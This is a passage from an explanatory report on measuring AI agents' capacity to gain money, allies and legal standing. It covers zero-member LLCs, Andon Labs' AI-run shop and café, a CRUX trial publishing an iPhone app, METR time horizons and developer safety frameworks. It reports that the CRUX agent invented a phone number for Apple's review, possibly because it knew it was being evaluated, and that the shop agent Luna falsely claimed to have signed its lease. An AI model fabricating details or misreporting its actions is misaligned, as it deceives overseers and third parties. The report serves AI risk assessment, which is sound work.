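The law determines whether an AI can gain standing in its own name, so a test of this would reveal nothing about the AI. Every agent would fail, however capable, until the law changed. A lawyer can answer the question by reading statutes and cases, and the answer should state the date and jurisdiction it applies to.

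### A company with nobody in it

AI Frontiers notes that the four laws do not settle whether software may run a company. Idaho's law includes a clause, reproduced in *Idaho Legislation*, that preserves the status of companies and other entities the state recognised before July 2022. Liebman cites the legal scholar Linda Halsey, who argued in 2024 that Idaho should repeal its ban because it conflicts with the legal personhood of companies that operate through AI. Some newer bills, including those in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin, would also bar AI from holding corporate office.

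Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, first made the best-known argument that software could run a company by itself in *Of Bitcoins and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014). The argument relies on the limited liability company, or LLC, an American type of business. An LLC's owners, called members, set most of its internal rules in a contract called the operating agreement.

In Bayern's argument, an existing person or company founds an LLC whose operating agreement commits it to follow a particular program's decisions. The founder then leaves, so the LLC has no members. It is still a legal person that can own property and make contracts, but now only software determines what it does. The software itself gains no rights. In *Memberless legal entities operated by autonomous systems*, which examines the argument under Swiss law, Häusermann says it applies to certain US states and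 adds that the company would own the software that runs it.

*In the Company of Robots* (Bayern, 2021) points out that the technique works regardless of how intelligent the software is. A ten-line script could run such a company as lawfully as the most capable model, so an AI's control of a company is little evidence of its ability. The technique also needs a founder who already has legal standing, so an AI's success would depend partly on finding a willing person or company.

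One objection is that the law may require an LLC to have at least one member, who could rewrite the operating agreement and take back control. Bayern (2019) replies that one person's formal authority makes little practical difference, particularly if a contract forbids that person to use it. He asks how an LLC with no members differs from one with thousands who can act only unanimously. His argument works well for everyday operations, but in a dispute a judge could summon the remaining member and might order that member to act, which would be impossible if the LLC had no members.

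Other critics expect courts to block the arrangement because it is too unfamiliar to judges, because it raises fears of a robot takeover, or because law exists to promote human rights. In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, Bayern (2019) rejects all three objections. This is a disagreement about what judges would do, so an assessor can't settle it by testing a model.

According to *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* (Rhee, 2025), American law requires the managers of a corporation to be human, but other firms may have a legal person, such as another company, as manager. An AI is not a legal person, so it can't hold the post of manager in either. Bayern's construction avoids this restriction by giving the software no post, so a ban on AI in corporate office might not affect it.

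Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, accepted Bayern's reasoning and found it alarming. His *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) argued that software could lawfully control most types of company in most countries, and that these companies would have their greatest advantage in crime. Governments would struggle to stop them because companies can move to a more permissive jurisdiction. Bayern agrees that one such jurisdiction could be enough, since courts elsewhere generally apply the law of a company's home state to its internal affairs.

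LoPucki also argued that governments, especially in the United States, often can't tell who controls the companies they register. If he is right, searching a register would not rule out companies controlled solely by software, and the lack of known examples is weak evidence that none exist.

Argentina's government wants to create such companies openly. In May 2026 it sent Congress a bill for "non-human corporations", which AI agents could run without shareholders. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) explains that even the most autonomous version would need a human representative for acts that require a person's signature. It would also need a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation and, where money-laundering rules apply, a human compliance officer.

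Argentina's government argues, in a text published by the president's office (Presidencia de la Nación), that legal personality makes it easier to identify the assets behind an AI's activities. Critics answer that the threat of prosecution restrains human executives but would do little to deter an algorithm. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reports that the government decided in August to change the rules on automated companies after objections. The proposal was still a bill in late September, when ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) reported that experts called it an unprecedented leap into the void. If Congress passes it, an agent that could not run an Argentine company in September might be able to run one the next year without any change in the model.

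### Who signs for Luna and Mona

Luna, the AI agent that runs Andon Market, can't own a shop, although the shop's website calls it "San Francisco's first AI-owned boutique" and attributes a motto to "Luna, Owner". The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) reports that Andon Labs' founders signed the lease. According to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*, which draws on NBC News's reporting, Luna claimed to have signed it, although the process legally required a human notary. An assessor who relied on Luna's account or the website would wrongly conclude that Luna has legal standing.

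Fortune reports that the lead agent at the Stockholm café posted the job advertisements, screened CVs, interviewed applicants by telephone and made the offers. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs speaks of "zero human decision-makers". But Andon Labs is the legal employer in San Francisco, so unpaid clerks at the shop there would have a claim against the company, not against Luna.

Andon Labs could hardly have opened a shop without a person signing for the agent, but that signature removes the obstacle that a test of legal standing would have to measure. The landlord agreed to let premises to two founders backed by a company. It is not known whether the landlord would have accepted an AI, or a company with no people in it, as a tenant.

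The trial also doesn't show that Luna could find someone to sign for it, because the founders had agreed to do so before Luna started work. A test of borrowed standing would be more informative if the person asked to sign had no prior reason to help and had to decide whether to accept responsibility for the agent's rent.

Mona, the café's agent, obtained an outdoor seating permit through a Swedish police service that did not require BankID, the national electronic identity. This is better evidence than Luna's lease because a public authority granted the permit on the agent's own application. But Mona was applying for a business that humans had set up, so the legal standing it used was not its own.

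The result also depends on how one service worked at the time. If the service had asked for BankID, Mona would have needed a human for the same application. An assessor who recorded only "obtained a permit" might conclude that Mona can deal with the Swedish authorities in general. The record should name the service, its checks and the date.

### An app in Apple's store

In *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues describe a trial in which an AI agent had to build a simple iPhone app and get it published in Apple's App Store. The trial was the first experiment of CRUX, a project to test AI on long, messy tasks in real settings. The researchers were less interested in the programming than in the steps around it, such as signing the app, publishing a privacy policy, completing Apple's questionnaires and passing its review.

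The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 in a framework called OpenClaw, with broad control of a virtual Mac. Humans had already created its email and Apple developer accounts, and its account on the code-hosting site GitHub. The preparation took about eight hours of their time and $50 in model use. The team also did two dry runs, without contacting Apple, to find faults in the software.

In the real run, the agent took 45 minutes and about $25 to write an app for breathing exercises, publish the privacy policy, fill in the forms and submit everything. Apple took ten days to approve the app, and the agent checked for news every five minutes, which brought the total to about $1,000. The checks cost $35 an hour at first, which would have come to $8,400 over ten days, but the agent changed its method without being told to and cut the cost to $3 an hour.

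Humans stepped in five times. Kapoor and colleagues attribute four of these to Apple's requirements or to faults in their own setup. For example, Apple's software blocks automated clicks on sensitive prompts such as two-factor authentication, and a person had to approve the app's release. The agent's framework also crashed once, and someone had to restart it. Only one intervention was avoidable, and it happened because the agent couldn't find login details that the team had given it earlier.

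The agent also invented a phone number for Apple's review instead of asking the team for a real one, and the app passed anyway. The team didn't notice the fake number until someone later checked the logs. The finished app works well, apart from a sound switch that does nothing.

Kapoor and colleagues conclude that the agent came extremely close to completing the task by itself. That is fair for the task as they defined it, which left certain steps to humans from the start, but those steps matter most for legal standing. A human had opened the developer account the agent used, and a human had to approve publication. The agent showed that it could do nearly all the work of a software publisher if someone else provided the legal identity.

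The trial didn't test persuasion either, because Apple's reviewers raised no objections for the agent to answer. The success shows that an acceptable app with acceptable forms can get through, but not how the agent would respond to a refusal. Apple approved this one submission with a false phone number in it, but that doesn't show the agent is skilled at deceiving reviewers, because Apple may not have checked the number.

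Even this result may not last. Kapoor and colleagues warned Apple four weeks before publishing, because spammers could use agents to submit thousands of apps. If Apple then tightens its review, the same agent could submit the same app next year and fail. Fundraising trials have a similar problem when donors lose interest, but Apple can change the odds for every agent at once with a single rule.

### What a simulated registry would measure

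A tester could build a copy of a company registry, with the same forms and instructions, and count how many applications an agent completes correctly. This would be a fair test of form-filling. The real forms are usually public and many of their rules are explicit, so the copy could be nearly exact. Success on the copy should predict success on the real forms much better than success with a simulated landlord predicts success with real landlords.

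But a correct form is only part of what an applicant needs. Take an AI-run company that wants a bank account:

P(account) = P(correct application) × P(bank accepts a correct application)

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a model completes 80% of bank applications correctly and that banks accept 5% of correct applications from AI-run companies. The model's chance of getting an account is then 4%. A better model that completes 96% correctly would have a chance of only 4.8%. If banks instead accepted half of correct applications, the weaker model's chance would rise to 40%. If the law forbade such accounts, a compliant bank would refuse both models. A large improvement in the sandbox can therefore matter less than a change in one bank's policy.

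The simulation can't supply the second probability, how often banks accept such companies, just as a simulated council can't show how readily a real one gives way to lobbying. A real compliance officer follows current law and the bank's own policy, may consult a colleague, and may become more suspicious after a run of bad applications. Someone would have to study real banks to estimate that probability.

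A sandbox could be more useful for measuring what an agent does when it reaches a step that requires a person. The agent might stop and ask for help, leave the field blank or make something up. The CRUX agent made up a phone number, and Luna said it had signed when it had not. A tester could easily recreate that choice with a simulated form that requires a real person's details, and repeat the test hundreds of times without involving any officials.

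Testers would need to word the instructions carefully. Kapoor and colleagues told their agent that they were evaluating it and would count unnecessary requests for human help, though it could freely ask for some kinds of help. They suggest that knowing about the evaluation may have led it to invent the number. The scoring rule may also have contributed, since asking for the real number could have looked like an unnecessary request. A tester could separate the two explanations by giving the agent the same form with and without the announcement, and with and without the penalty for asking.

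## Why do short tests say little about slow accumulation?

An agent that gets a bank account or a reliable supplier can use it to gain more resources, but the gains may take years to add up. Most tests end much sooner. The 15 online businesses in Make Me a Million-Bench ran for 77 hours, and Andon Market had traded for only about five months when the press reported how much of its money was gone. Any estimate of what an agent could build up in three years has to rely on a much shorter record.

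### Growth rates that look alike at first

Suppose that two agents start with $100,000 each, and that one increases its holdings by 1% a week and the other by 3%. Each week's gain enlarges the sum on which the agent earns the next, so after n weeks

holdings = $100,000 × (1 + weekly growth rate)ⁿ

| Time | At 1% a week | At 3% a week |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | $104,060 | $112,551 |
| 1 year | $168,000 | $465,000 |
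| 3 years | $472,000 | $10,060,000 |

After four weeks, the two agents' money differs by only 8.5% of the starting sum. After three years, the first agent has multiplied its money by about 4.7 and the second by about 100.

Luck can easily hide a difference that small. Suppose that the results of four-week runs by the same agent have a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 40 points. The number of runs that a tester needs for each model is

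n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ / d)²

where σ is the standard deviation and d is the difference to be detected. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real difference. With σ = 40 and d = 8.5, n comes to about 350. Andon Labs has one shop in San Francisco.

Longer runs reduce the number of runs needed but not the total trading time. If each month's luck is independent of the last, about 27 one-year runs or nine three-year runs would be enough. Either option takes about 27 years of trading per model, as do the 350 short runs. But long runs show what happens later, whereas a tester with only short runs has to assume that the first month's growth rate continues.

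That assumption is often wrong for a business. Luna's early spending included opening stock, which a shop doesn't buy again every month, while publicity can inflate early sales. One shop also can't keep growing 3% a week for long. The agent would have to open more shops or find another line of business, and the first four weeks would not have tested whether it could.

### Successes too rare to see

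A tester who sees no success in 20 runs can't conclude that success is impossible. The highest true success rate p that is compatible with this result at 95% confidence solves

(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 14%. If the true rate is 0.1%, twenty runs will show nothing 98% of the time (0.999²⁰ ≈ 0.98). Yet 10,000 deployed copies of the same agent would produce ten successes on average. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 runs without a success.

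Andon Labs ran into this problem with a radio station run by Gemini, which played a listener's request for a song strongly associated with Nazi marches. The company couldn't run hundreds of stations to find out how often that would happen, so it copied the station's history up to the request and replayed the moment 25 times with each of four models, as Lukas Petersson explained in his 2026 talk. Grok 4.3 played the song in over 90% of the trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never did. By the same calculation as before, a model that never played the song in 25 trials could still have a true rate of up to 11%.

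Replaying works for the radio request because the agent makes the decision in a moment. If success depends on three years of dealings with suppliers and officials, there is no single moment to replay.

Repeated runs may also provide less information than their number suggests. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, gives an example from software. An agent based on GPT-5 was tested on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them and failed every time on another third. Twenty failures on one task would therefore be weak evidence about a similar task. Likewise, twenty runs of a candle shop in one street are mostly evidence about candle shops in that street. The 14% limit holds only if the runs sample the same range of conditions that deployed agents would meet.

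The number of successes could also differ widely from the expected ten. Ten thousand copies pursuing the same opportunity may get in one another's way so that none succeeds, but if one copy finds a method that works and shares it, thousands might succeed.

### When a few cases dominate the average

So far we have treated success as yes or no, but its size matters too, and business successes are extremely uneven in size. In 2001 the economist Robert Axtell used US census data for 1997 to show that the number of firms falls only slowly as size rises. His fitted curve implies that about nine of every 100 firms with at least 100 employees have at least 1,000, and about nine of every 100 of those have at least 10,000. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed, because a few very large cases account for much of the total.

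Returns on start-ups follow a similar pattern. Correlation Ventures, an American investment firm, looked at more than 21,000 financings between 2004 and 2013. About 65% returned less than the amount invested, 4% returned at least ten times that amount, and 0.4% returned at least fifty times. If an investor had put one dollar into each of 100 start-ups with these proportions, the best four would have returned at least $67 in total, more than the worst 65 combined.

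A small sample usually misses the cases that matter most. Twenty start-ups picked at random from this group would include none of the tenfold successes 44% of the time, and none of the fiftyfold successes 92% of the time. The average of a sample that missed them would be too low, while the average of the occasional sample that included a fiftyfold success would be far too high. An assessor with only one sample can't tell whether its average is too low or too high.

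Compounding can produce this pattern without any difference in skill. Suppose that, for the agent that grows by 1% a week on average with a spread of 40 points every four weeks, each four-week result is independent and its logarithm follows a bell curve. After three years the average copy has 4.7 times its starting money, but the median copy has lost about two thirds of it. The gap is entirely due to a few very lucky copies. For the agent that grows by 3%, the average is about 100 times the starting sum and the median about ten times. A tester who ran a few three-year trials of the slower agent would probably see most of them lose money, and might reasonably but wrongly report that the agent can't accumulate anything.

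### Time that a simulator can't compress

A simulator can take an agent through a year of business in hours, as Vending-Bench 2 does, because the agent's work is reading and writing text. Real trading partners take longer. Suppose a wholesaler lets new customers pay 30 days after delivery and raises their credit limit after six on-time payments. However fast the agent works, it needs about six months to earn the higher limit. A simulated wholesaler can get through those months in a minute, but only by following a rule the tester wrote. The real one might require two payments, or twenty, or might never extend more credit to a shop without a human owner.

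Resistance also takes time to build up. The AI Village's second fundraiser met stricter rules and less welcoming websites than the first, partly because of what agents had done in between. Running the first 30-day fundraiser faster would not have revealed this. Similarly, a two-week trial of the Stockholm café would have recorded only its lively opening.

A short test can also miss successes that take time to appear. A volunteer who brings friends to a park clean-up may become a regular organiser a year later, and a competitor may need months to notice a good idea and copy it.

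An agent running the café made a related error when staff at Andon Labs asked it to justify the opening hours. It concluded from past sales that the hours were right, because nobody had bought anything outside them. Petersson pointed out that the café had never been open at any other time. An assessor who treats a quiet first month as evidence about the second year makes much the same mistake.

### The model changes before the lease runs out

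Andon Labs signed a three-year lease in San Francisco. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). At that pace, about 14 successive models would appear before the lease ended. Researchers running a long trial must therefore either keep the old model and get a result about a system that few people still use, or switch to a new one and change what they are testing.

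The café has already switched models. Petersson reported that it lost 6,000 over a few months under Gemini 3.1 Pro, without giving the currency or including fixed costs. Andon Labs then put GPT-5.5 in charge, and results appeared to improve. Gemini had accepted a customer's request for a 99% discount, while GPT-5.5 was much harder to pressure. It even refused a free item to an influencer who offered to promote the café to a claimed 17,000 followers, though Petersson thought the promotion might have been worth the cost. But Gemini had managed the opening weeks, with newspaper coverage and unusual demand, and GPT-5.5 took over a café that already had suppliers, staff and some regular trade. Without a comparison group, the accounts from before and after the switch can't show how much of the difference was due to the new model.

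An assessor also cannot assume that each new model will do at least as well as the last. Petersson links Claude Opus 4.8's poor score on Vending-Bench to Anthropic's statement that it had removed a part of the training meant to develop business skills. If he is right, a developer's training decision can reverse a trend that a long trial was meant to establish.

For some purposes, it is better to test the business than the model. An owner who wants to make money will switch to a better model when one comes out, and the new model takes over the bank balance, the permits and the suppliers' goodwill. Influence can therefore accumulate across a series of models, even if none of them was in place long enough to build it alone. A trial that allowed upgrades and recorded the state of the business at every handover could measure this. Its result would be attributable to the business, its backers and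 all the models together.

### What METR's time horizons measure

The best-known attempt to put AI progress on a scale of time is METR's "time horizon". METR gives software tasks to human experts, records or estimates how long they need, and then gives the same tasks to AI agents. For each agent it fits a curve of the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

where t is the time that a task takes a human expert and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is h, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time.

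METR published its latest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on The Information, reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish has been doubling every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would double ten times in three years, growing by a factor of about 1,000.

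According to METR, a one-week horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, not how long it can run by itself. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR uses "long task" to mean work like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem. It counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a long task, because 1,000 people could each do one.

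Running a shop combines short tasks that recur every day, such as ordering bread, with work that depends on everything the shop has done before, such as building a reputation. An agent that can only complete short tasks could therefore still accumulate a lot, for example by doing a one-hour job 1,000 times and saving the fee each time.

The horizon also can't be extended to three years by multiplying weekly success rates. If the period is treated as 156 weekly tasks, all essential and each with a 50% chance of success, the overall probability of success is 0.5¹⁵⁶, which is practically zero. Even at 99% a week, it is only 21%. But one failed task rarely ends a business. Luna ordered too many candles and the shop stayed open. Results over three years depend on whether the agent notices its mistakes and how much harm they do, and a curve fitted to tasks that end in success or failure includes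 neither. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) uses METR's public data to study how an agent's risk of failure changes during a task. It lists five possible sources of bias in estimates from repeated runs, including correlated runs and errors in the human times.

The tasks also leave out most dealings with other people. METR designed its original tasks to be self-contained and checkable by software, and acknowledges that most jobs involve working with others and aren't scored this way. The November update added some tasks that need judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one of these, models designed tests for METR's researchers, who found none of the tests useful. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. Choosing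 what kind of shop a street needs seems closer to this kind of work than to debugging.

The figures for the longest tasks are also the least certain. Before the update, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and Faisal notes that most human times in the new set are estimates. METR (2026) explained in March that, when the older set was becoming too easy, correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The factor of 1,000 therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed gain in ability.

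A one-week horizon implies that an agent is unlikely to be limited by its ability to write the software for an online business or analyse its accounts, but it doesn't show whether the business would attract customers.

### When early signs are enough

An assessor who only wants to give warning may not need these long forecasts, because it can be enough to know that an agent's holdings are growing and roughly how fast. Rapid growth is also much easier to detect. An agent that gained 10% a week would be 42 points ahead of the 1% agent after four weeks, and with the same spread as before, detecting the difference would take 14 runs per model instead of 350. Short tests are therefore best at detecting the fast growth that leaves the least time to react, though they are poor at telling slow growth from very slow growth.

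METR's data offer some support for relying on growth rates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons under different assumptions about how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. An error that affects all models alike shifts the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. The slope could change if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger human experts, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check for this bias.

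Noisy estimates can also be good enough to change a forecast. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, expected the longest horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. In early March, the estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. Cotra did not take the number literally, but concluded that the January forecast was much too low. News in November of tasks lasting a working week supported that conclusion.

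All this helps only if the indicator tracks what matters. METR's horizons grow steadily, but performance on real work may not keep pace. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's chart with internal data from OpenAI and Google on tasks from their research work. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's real ones and 41 times as long as Google's, and OpenAI's had grown much more slowly since June than the chart suggests. The 80% standard may exaggerate the gap, since no model could meet it at any length if more than a fifth of the tasks were impossible as described. Still, a growth rate from clean software tasks should not be applied to shops and landlords, where nobody has measured one.

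Rising success rates on real work are hard to interpret too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers tasks that its researchers delegate to agents. The agents' unaided success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). But the mix of tasks had changed, so the researchers may have just learned what to delegate. An indicator of an agent's influence could likewise rise because its backers learned which customers to send it to.

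A warning must also leave time to act. Suppose an assessor raises the alarm when an agent has a tenth of the holdings that would be worrying. If the holdings grow by 3% a week, they will reach the worrying level in about 78 weeks, and at 10% a week they will reach it in about 24. A trial that takes six months to run and review would be adequate for the slower agent but too late for the faster one. Some gains are also sudden. In the committee with 50, 49 and 1 votes, a single extra vote takes the largest member from two thirds of the power to all of it, and nobody could have predicted that jump from earlier growth rates.

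Even where these conditions hold, rapid growth in a short test with real customers is a good reason for concern, but a lack of growth is only a weak reason for comfort, because rare or slow successes often fail to show. How the agent handles money may be more informative at this stage than how much it earns. Andon Labs' radio stations were supposed to become lasting businesses, and one sold an advertising slot for $250, but they spent what they earned almost at once, partly on new songs. An agent that does this can't compound its gains, however much it earns. An assessor can see the habit in the accounts within days, though the next model put in charge may not have it.

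## Can tests of separate skills add up to a measure of the whole?

An assessor who can't wait three years to see whether a shop grows can instead test the separate skills needed to grow it. AI developers already test this way for weapons and cyberattacks. The leading companies publish safety frameworks, which list the dangers they test for and what they will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. The categories in these frameworks mostly leave out the ability to gain money, allies and legal standing.

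### What developers test for now

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), still the latest version, tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that crosses the "High" threshold in any of them needs safeguards before release, and one that crosses the "Critical" threshold also needs them during development. Gaining money falls under a separate category, Autonomous Replication and Adaptation. OpenAI defines this as the ability to survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire resources to keep operating and expand, and commit illegal activities that together cause severe harm, so an agent that got rich legally would not fit the definition. This is a research category, meaning that OpenAI is still working out how to measure the ability and has set no threshold for it.

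Persuasion was the category closest to winning allies, but OpenAI stopped tracking it in April 2025. OpenAI said that its framework covers only severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that persuasion did not meet the criteria. It also thought that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. To be tracked, a risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI did not say which of these criteria persuasion failed to meet.

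Influence that builds up slowly would be hard to fit to at least one of OpenAI's criteria for tracking a risk, because nobody can yet measure it well. A company deciding whether to release a model understandably wants to track risks it can measure, but a danger can then go untracked because nobody has built a good test for it. OpenAI created the research categories partly for such cases, but did not include persuasion.

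OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) assigns persuasion to other safeguards: the Model Spec (which describes how the company wants its models to behave), limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These may well reduce harm, but none measures how persuasive a model is.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, brings back part of the subject as "harmful manipulation", alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models lists the same four risks and lets each company define its own risk tiers. OpenAI has defined three tiers for each of the other risks but none for manipulation, and it calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory". The company thinks monitoring after release may work better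 than testing before it. That is reasonable for influence operations, which need an audience that a laboratory can't supply, but monitoring can only detect a campaign after it has begun.

OpenAI comes closest to setting a threshold for money in its top tier for loss of control. One example in that tier is a model that can "acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures". OpenAI gives no amount, and it describes the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory except where they concern self-improvement. An agent running a lawful business might also face no countermeasures.

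When OpenAI (2026) published this document, it called the older Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. It has since promised to revise that framework, but the changes described in its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) concern monitoring, alignment and security. In late September, the company was still working on a framework for its new practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

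The thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI systems, and the automation of research, but not earning money, winning support or gaining legal rights. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework comes closer to covering the ability to win allies. In September 2025 the company added a threshold for harmful manipulation, which applies to models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. But an agent can also win allies without manipulating anyone, by paying on time and keeping its promises. None of the three companies has a separate category for legal standing.

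### Multiplying the stages

OpenAI's tests for biological weapons divide the route to an attack into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. This lets testers study each stage without anyone attempting the whole route. If every stage is necessary and a model fails one of them, testers can also infer that it can't complete the route. OpenAI similarly writes that some evaluations can help rule out a dangerous capability, though passing them does not prove that the model has it.

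A tester could split a route to influence in the same way. An agent might have to register a company, open a bank account, find paying customers, hire someone and obtain a permit. If it succeeds at each stage 80% of the time, and the stages are independent, then

P(whole route) = 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 33%

But an agent that one bank turns away can apply to another. With three independent tries at each stage, it fails a stage only if all three tries fail:

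P(one stage) = 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%

P(whole route) = 0.992⁵ ≈ 96%

The agent's skill is the same in both calculations. A tester who allows one attempt per stage and reports 33% may therefore be describing an agent that would nearly always succeed in practice.

Retries also make failure in a test weaker evidence that an agent can't get through a stage. Twenty straight failures can't rule out a true success rate of 14%, and an agent with that rate and ten independent tries would get through the stage 78% of the time. The tester can rule out the whole route only by finding a stage where success is close to impossible or where an agent gets very few chances.

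Multiplying the stage scores magnifies small errors in them. If the true rate at each stage is 90%, not 80%, the chance of completing the route with one attempt at each stage is 59%, not 33%. Errors of this size are common. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examined the airline tasks in τ-bench, the customer-service test, and found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had caused a measure of agents' reliability over five attempts to understate it by nearly 50%. The paper also cites studies in which faulty tool use accounted for half or more of failed tasks, so a zero at one stage may mean that the agent lacked a working browser.

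### When the stages are not independent

Multiplying the scores gives the right overall rate only if success at each stage is independent of success at the others. If the same runs fail at every stage, perhaps because the agent is hopeless in one line of business and good in all the others, the whole route succeeds 80% of the time. The whole route never succeeds if every run fails at exactly one stage. Something like this could happen if an agent that spent enough to win customers had too little left to hire anyone. Five scores of 80% are compatible with any overall success rate from 0% to 80%, so the tester has to run some of the stages together to find the actual rate.

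The outcomes of repeated tries at the same stage can also be related. Suppose that one application in five has a flaw that every bank will notice, and that the same is true of the other stages. Trying again then doesn't help, and the 96% falls back to 33%. This is a realistic worry, since METR's GPT-5 agent failed some software tasks on every try. But an agent that learned from each refusal would do better than the 96%, which assumes that tries are independent.

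A human helper can complete a stage for the agent. If the agent can never open a bank account but succeeds 80% of the time at each of the other four stages, multiplying the five success rates gives zero. Once somebody opens the account for it, its chance of completing the route is 41%. Andon Labs signed the lease for Luna, and the CRUX team created the developer account for its app-building agent. A zero therefore shows that the agent needs help at that stage. To conclude that the agent can't complete the route, the tester would also have to show that it can't find a helper, and the ability to win help is one of the hardest parts of influence to test.

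The agent may also take a route the tester didn't think of. A tester who assumed that every Swedish permit application needs an electronic identity would have wrongly scored Mona at zero on permits. If a tester correctly rules out one route but overlooks ten others, each with an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of them works is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Barnett and Thiergart regard such oversights as a basic limit on evaluation, because AI systems may have different strengths from the people who list the routes.

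Stage tests can also overstate an ability. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published in August 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gives an example from biology. In one study, non-experts who used a leading AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on completing several stages of the work. The trial may have been too small to detect a modest benefit, but it shows why a large improvement in written protocols should not be taken to mean an equal improvement in the laboratory.

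Testing stages separately works best when there is a stage that nobody can avoid. A nuclear bomb-maker, for example, needs fissile material and can't substitute anything else for it. Routes to influence have few such stages, because one resource can replace another. An agent without customers can fund itself with donations, and one without a permit can buy a business that already has it. Stage tests are still useful for showing where an agent needs help and for tracking whether it needs less help over time.

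### Paid work as a stand-in for money

Paid remote work is the best-developed proxy for an agent's ability to earn. The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects that a client has paid a professional to do. An agent's score is the percentage of projects on which evaluators judge its work to be at least as good as the professional's.

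The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, from November 2026, gives 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The top score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months. This is good evidence that agents can now do a lot of paid work, because the projects came from a real market rather than from a test designer.

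The index may understate what an agent could earn. Freelancers choose their jobs, and an agent that could recognise the 41% of jobs it does well could take only those and have few unhappy clients. Some clients would also accept slightly worse work at a much lower price.

But doing the work is only one part of earning a living from it:

income = bids × share won × share accepted × fee − costs

The index measures only the share of work accepted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent bids for 200 jobs a month at $200 each and wins 5% of them. If clients pay only for acceptable work, an acceptance rate of 2.5% brings in about $50 before costs, and 41.3% brings in about $826. If the agent wins only 1% of its bids, the $826 falls to about $165. These factors also affect one another, since an agent that disappoints six clients in ten will get bad reviews and win fewer bids the next month.

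Finding clients may be the harder part. Three weeks after Anthropic published the 41.3% figure, the same model failed to find enough customers to cover its costs in *Make Me a Million-Bench*, though the trial's time limit and ban on approaching strangers made customers harder to find.

The index also doesn't measure whether the agent would keep what it earned. A person or company has to hold the bank account and can empty it. Even with full control of its money, an agent might give it away in discounts, as Claudius did, or spend it at once, as the radio stations did.

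The index also does not measure how much influence the money would buy. An agent could spend $10,000 on a lawyer who wins it a permit, or on advertising that everyone ignores. Since money only weakly predicts a lobbying group's success, a tester should not convert earnings into influence at a fixed rate. A tester could study how well models turn money into influence separately, by giving several models the same sum and the same goal and comparing what each achieves with what happens when nobody spends anything.

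### The same skill from different starting points

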